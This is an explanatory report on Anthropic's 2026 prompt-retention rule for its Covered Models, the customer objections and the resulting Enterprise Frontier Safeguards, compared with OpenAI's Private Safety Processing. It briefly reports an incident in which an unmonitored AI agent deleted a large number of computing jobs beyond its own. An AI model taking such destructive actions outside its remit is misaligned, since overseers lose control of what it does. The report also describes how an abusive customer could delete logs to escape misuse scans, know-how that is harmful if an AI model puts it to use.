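A business with zero data retention (ZDR) had no stored prompts that a court could order preserved. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models. Customers using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 had to accept thirty-day storage of every prompt and output. Large customers objected, and OpenAI offered an alternative. By late November, Anthropic was letting some businesses keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. A provider's software can still search logs stored this way, but the provider's employees can't read what the software finds.

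### From the June rule to the November rollout

The thirty-day rule applies to Covered Models, Anthropic's term for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, for example in cybersecurity, and would do more damage if misused. Anthropic designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Covered Models on 9 June, the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. Any commercial customer can use the Fable models, but only approved partners can use the Mythos models.

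Most customers noticed little change, because Anthropic already kept their traffic for up to thirty days. The rule mainly affected organisations with ZDR. On Anthropic's own platform, they can turn on retention for one workspace, a part of the account with its own settings, and keep ZDR in the others. A law firm could use Fable 5 for its marketing in one workspace and an older Claude model, with ZDR, for client files in another. Anthropic didn't impose the rule on its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

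On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for abuse across related requests without showing the text to OpenAI's employees. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was working on its own alternative. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as a retreat from the June policy. It was one for the customers with the most bargaining power, but thirty days was still the default minimum for every Covered Model on 24 November, including Fable 5.2. The June policy also continued for subscribers who weren't enterprises, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

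Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic planned to release an early version of EFS on 23 November. Businesses apply through a form, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI had intended to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. Its documentation of 6 November describes the system as available, but customers need OpenAI's approval for ZDR and must meet further technical conditions. Neither system is therefore in general use, and neither company appears to have published how many customers have it.

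### Anthropic's case for compulsory logs

Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that some serious misuse is spread over many requests, sessions and accounts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, summarises a narrower argument from the risk report Anthropic published on 14 August. Attackers sometimes take over a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer's own systems, data or staff. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

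This may be the better argument to make to a bank, which may doubt that its employees are developing weapons but has good reason to want to know about a stolen key.

An incident at Anthropic, described in the commentary, illustrates the difference that stored text can make. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for dangerous biology requests were off for about 50,000 people who worked for its human-feedback vendors. The same setting stopped the system from recording flags, so there were none to review for roughly 133 million exchanges. But Anthropic had kept transcripts. It used a Claude model to search them and found no concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that weren't part of authorised testing.

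In the other incident, an AI agent that Anthropic wasn't monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Both incidents involved Anthropic's staff or contractors, and records of their work are much less sensitive than a hospital's. The classifier gap is also a poor argument for a thirty-day retention period, since a thirty-day log would have covered about one of the eleven months.

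There is little public evidence of misuse of the Covered Models themselves. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except in the copying case mentioned earlier. Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the report's coverage period ended, so the absence of cases doesn't prove much. A more capable model could also do more damage in a single attack. Anthropic calls its approach "conservative", and it is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to known attacks on these models.

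The temporary return of ZDR weakens the case that the logs are indispensable. Anthropic limits the offer to eligible organisations' own internal business applications, keeps its real-time classifiers running and can withdraw the offer after misuse. Those conditions probably keep out most dishonest customers, but they do much less about stolen keys. If a thief had stolen a key from one of these organisations in October and used it with Fable 5.1, Anthropic would have had no stored prompts to reconstruct the attack from.

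Anthropic knew the policy could cost it business. It predicted in the risk report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

### Why customers objected

Some organisations avoided Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Such a test loses its value if the questions leak and developers train on them. The foundation didn't want Anthropic to keep a copy at all, however careful its reviewers were.

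Much of the problem for regulated businesses was that another company would be storing their data. Anthropic says customers told it they would have to notify their own clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some also have to control who sees certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They wanted anyone reviewing a flag to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared for the work, but they didn't necessarily object to the review itself.

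Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. A hospital that asks a model to summarise a patient's letter needs the text processed for a few seconds. Keeping the letter for another thirty days serves a different purpose, detecting abuse. That purpose may well be legitimate, but the hospital could have to explain why it requires thirty days rather than seven. Anthropic's announcements offer little help with this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company doesn't claim that detection requires thirty days.

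Moving the log into the hospital's own cloud account doesn't remove this duty, because the hospital is still storing the letter, but it does mean that one fewer outside company holds it. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that privacy-preserving designs might comply with the GDPR and HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, depending on how companies implement them and what regulators advise.

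The main privacy risk of a longer retention window is that stored data can also leak, and the amount exposed grows in proportion to the window. If a company sends 10,000 prompts a day, a thirty-day log holds about 300,000 prompts at any moment and a ninety-day log about 900,000. Someone who broke into the store could take them all at once. With ZDR, the provider has no such store, although the company may keep logs of its own.

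AI companies have security failures, though these don't necessarily expose customer data. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. The key gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and said no customer data was exposed.

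Customers also worried about who decides what counts as abuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* called the June rule a huge adjustment for enterprises and observed that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of the safeguards, with no real public governance. A security company whose ordinary work looks like hacking could reasonably want to know the criteria before agreeing to let outsiders read its flagged prompts. According to *Comparing*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published specific criteria as of early September.

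Some large customers supported the rule. Anthropic's June page, reproduced in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for being open about how it handled and retained data. In September, Stripe also endorsed EFS, which would let it keep the conversation logs in its own AWS environment. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, so they are weak evidence of how customers in general felt. Help Net Security makes the same point about the more than 100 businesses that advised on EFS, a self-selected group of large buyers.

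### Where the cloud platforms keep the data

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, their prompts don't leave AWS. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in a copy dated 23 October 2026, agrees with AWS's terms on this.

AWS customers can buy Claude in two ways. Claude Platform on AWS works like Anthropic's direct API, and Anthropic handles the retained data. A company that reads about one service while using the other could easily be wrong about where its prompts are.

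Anthropic says that data from Google Cloud customers stays in Google Cloud too, which seems to conflict with Google's August 2026 terms, which required the data to be shared. Both can be true if Anthropic examines the data inside Google Cloud without taking a copy, or if Google has changed its terms since August. A customer with strict confidentiality duties would have to ask which explanation is correct.

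On Microsoft Foundry, retention applies to a whole Azure subscription. An organisation with ZDR therefore has to create a separate subscription to use a Covered Model.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank adopts EFS with all its options. When an employee sends a prompt to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's inline classifiers still check it. The prompt and the model's answer then go into storage in the bank's own cloud account, for example on Amazon S3. The bank holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the record of who has opened the data. According to Metz, the bank must keep the text for thirty days.

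The cloud service runs software from Anthropic that searches this store for serious misuse and for behaviour that suggests a stolen key. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software would do "occasional 15-minute scans".

If a scan finds something, the bank gets an alert with details of the conversations. Its own staff read them and decide what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but Turow said it couldn't access the related data. In September, Anthropic had mentioned only that flags would go to the customer. Anthropic's alert is important for safety because the company learns that something happened even if the bank doesn't report it.

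The bank can choose separately whether to use customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review, so two businesses that both use EFS can have quite different protection. One could, for example, manage the keys but leave the encrypted data with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage, reads, writes and transfers. Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

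### OpenAI's three arrangements

OpenAI's closest equivalent is ZDR with Private Safety Processing. The customer provides the storage, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests there. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. OpenAI's employees don't see the text unless the customer shares it, for example to appeal.

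The name "zero data retention" (ZDR) can mislead, because "zero" describes what OpenAI retains, while the customer has to store content it might otherwise have discarded. A company that chose ZDR so that no copy would exist, as the ARC Prize Foundation wanted, now gets less protection than before.

OpenAI's *Data controls* documentation describes two more arrangements, and OpenAI can impose either on particular customers by making a model ineligible for their exemption. Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it.

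Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who controls the keys | What the log contains | What the provider sees after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule, direct API | Anthropic | Anthropic; customer-managed keys for eligible organisations | All traffic, for at least 30 days | The text, through approved reviewers |
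| EFS with all options | Customer's cloud account | Customer | All traffic, for 30 days | An alert without the text |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Customer | Period not given in the documentation | Category and severity |
| Private Retention | OpenAI | Not given in the documentation | Flagged content and a sample of requests | No human review unless the law requires it |
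| Safety Retention | OpenAI | Not given in the documentation | Flagged content | The text, if staff review it |

In August, OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own servers with encryption keys that customers would control. The documentation for Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys, and refers readers to an appendix of a technical white paper for more. This matters to customers because whoever holds the keys can normally decrypt the log.

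Private Retention may also keep less than its name suggests. OpenAI's terms for the Decisions API, which follows the same policy as the Responses API, say that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If OpenAI sampled one request in ten at random, the chance that the sample would include both of the harmless-looking questions from Houze's attacker would be one in a hundred. OpenAI doesn't say how large its sample is or how it selects the requests.

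Customers can use Private Retention and Safety Retention with only three of OpenAI's listed endpoints, which generate text or decisions. Image generation, speech and embeddings are excluded. The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies under Private Retention too.

OpenAI presents Private Safety Processing as a way to keep offering ZDR, in contrast to providers that require retention. But it has reserved the power to end ZDR for a particular customer and model. OpenAI decides customer by customer, while Anthropic's rule applies by default to everyone who uses a Covered Model, with exceptions made afterward. Most OpenAI customers with ZDR may never be affected by this power, but they can't rule it out when planning and might have to move sensitive work to another model at short notice.

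### Trusting the software that reads the logs

In both companies' systems, software written by the provider has to read the customer's text to find abuse. *Comparing* points out that data employees can't see may still be visible to systems. If the scanner could copy whole prompts into its alerts, the customer's control of the storage would protect very little.

Confidential computing and remote attestation can limit what such software does. Confidential computing runs the scanner in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the hardware produces a signed measurement of the scanner, and the customer's key service checks it before releasing the decryption key. If someone has altered the scanner, the measurement no longer matches and the text stays encrypted. Someone still has to inspect the approved scanner's code so the customer knows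 it sends out nothing except a short alert.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses these methods and lists problems with them, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because attackers change their tactics. If OpenAI or Anthropic improves a scanner every week, the customer has to approve a new program every week or trust the company to approve it. A new version could scan for more kinds of behaviour or include more detail in its alerts.

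Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS that such a system is entirely feasible but that verification is the hard part. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by early September, according to *Comparing*, and Anthropic had given few technical details of EFS.

Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. The inline classifiers would then have to run in the same protected environment as the models, or OpenAI would lose the checks that now stop blatant requests.

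### How much the scans can see

Logs may be kept for thirty days without each scan covering all thirty. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic hadn't said how long a period it analyses. Turow's phrase "15-minute scans" could describe either how long a scan lasts or how much traffic it covers.

In the earlier counting model, one check of thirty days of flags had an 18% chance of detecting the slow campaign. If a scan with the same five-flag threshold counts only the last seven days, the average is 0.7 flags and the chance falls to about 0.08%, even though the older text is still in storage. A running score for each account could make up for some of this, if the software keeps one.

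One advantage of customer-held storage for investigations is that the customer may keep the text for longer. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, while Metz reported a thirty-day requirement. Both reports can be right if thirty days is a minimum. A bank that kept its logs for a year could then reconstruct an espionage campaign that went unnoticed for 122 days, the median in Mandiant's investigations. Anthropic's thirty-day log would not go back far enough. Few businesses that objected to Anthropic storing their data for thirty days are likely to want it stored anywhere for a year, but customer-held storage would let them choose.

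The scanner could also rescan old traffic. If Anthropic improved its classifier, it could send the new version to customers' accounts and run it on everything still in storage. Neither company has announced plans to do this.

### Attacks on several customers at once

Attacks on different customers are harder to connect when each customer holds its own logs. Suppose a thief steals API keys from four banks and sends a quarter of the requests for one campaign through each. If all four sets of prompts were in Anthropic's log, an investigator could compare them and might find the same file names or unusual wording. With EFS, each bank has only its own set, which may not be suspicious enough by itself to trigger an alert.

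If the scans do raise alerts at all four banks, Anthropic can see that the alerts arrived at about the same time and perhaps that they concern the same kind of activity. It can also compare whatever usage records it has. To compare the prompts, it would have to ask all four banks to share them, and the banks' lawyers might need more than thirty days to agree. At least one bank should therefore place a hold on its logs while they discuss the request.

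OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain whether Private Safety Processing can match requests in one customer's storage with those in another's. The system might compare derived records, such as scrambled fingerprints of prompts, but these would still reveal that two customers had sent something similar.

Splitting the logs interferes less with detecting bulk copying. The people who copied Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts would have struggled to get each account approved for EFS, so their traffic would have stayed in Anthropic's ordinary logs. Splitting mainly weakens the detection of attacks that use genuine customers' credentials, such as the hacktivist's campaign with stolen keys in spring 2026.

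### When the customer is the abuser

An alert is of little use if it goes only to the person responsible for the misuse. Suppose a small company with EFS is secretly developing malware. When it receives the alert, it learns that its activity has been noticed and can change its methods. It also controls the storage, so it may be able to delete the relevant prompts before the next scan or anyone asks for them.

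Anthropic would at least get its own alert, and could suspend the company without seeing the text. OpenAI could do the same based on the category and severity. Both keep their inline classifiers running, so a plain request for ransomware might still be blocked on arrival. But if the company said it had been testing a client's defences, neither provider could check that from its own records.

A provider could make deletion harder. Amazon S3, for example, has a setting that prevents anyone from deleting a file before a chosen date. The provider could also compare the number of requests it processed with the number of entries in the store, and treat a mismatch as a warning. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither safeguard. OpenAI leaves its technical requirements for ZDR with Private Safety Processing to a separate guide.

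Vetting customers probably prevents more misuse than any of these measures. Both companies approve customers first, and a global bank is unlikely to use its official account to plan cyber attacks. A dishonest employee is a more realistic risk, particularly an administrator who can both manage the storage and receive the alerts. The bank can reduce that risk by giving the two jobs to different people, which is common practice in financial firms.

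### Alerts the provider cannot check

False alarms are harder to correct when the provider can't read the text. In the earlier counting example, only about one alert in 22 was real, so if OpenAI automatically suspended every account with such an alert, most of the suspended customers would be innocent. It could instead wait for each customer to explain, but it would have to take the explanation largely on trust.

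The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. Customers can investigate an alert in their own systems and share evidence if they appeal, provided they understand why the software raised it. An alert that reads "cyber, high severity" and points to a long coding session could take a reviewer hours to resolve.

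Customers know things that the provider doesn't. A bank's security team can find out in minutes whether a colleague was running an authorised test, while an Anthropic reviewer who read the same prompts might never be sure. For an honest customer with enough staff, local review may therefore be more accurate than the June arrangement, as well as more private.

Smaller companies may not have the staff to review alerts. Gogia described ZDR as moving the burden of investigation to the customer, and Help Net Security reports that a regulated firm's security team must now staff the alert queue. If nobody reads an alert that arrives on a Friday night, someone with a stolen key could use it all weekend. Anthropic could suspend the key, but it would have to decide from the alert alone whether to cut off a paying customer.

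The provider also gets less feedback on its mistakes when customers review the flagged text. Its own reviewers could find out which rules produce false alarms and correct them. Without them, the provider learns of a false alarm only if the customer reports it, and a busy security team has little reason to report every alert it dismisses.
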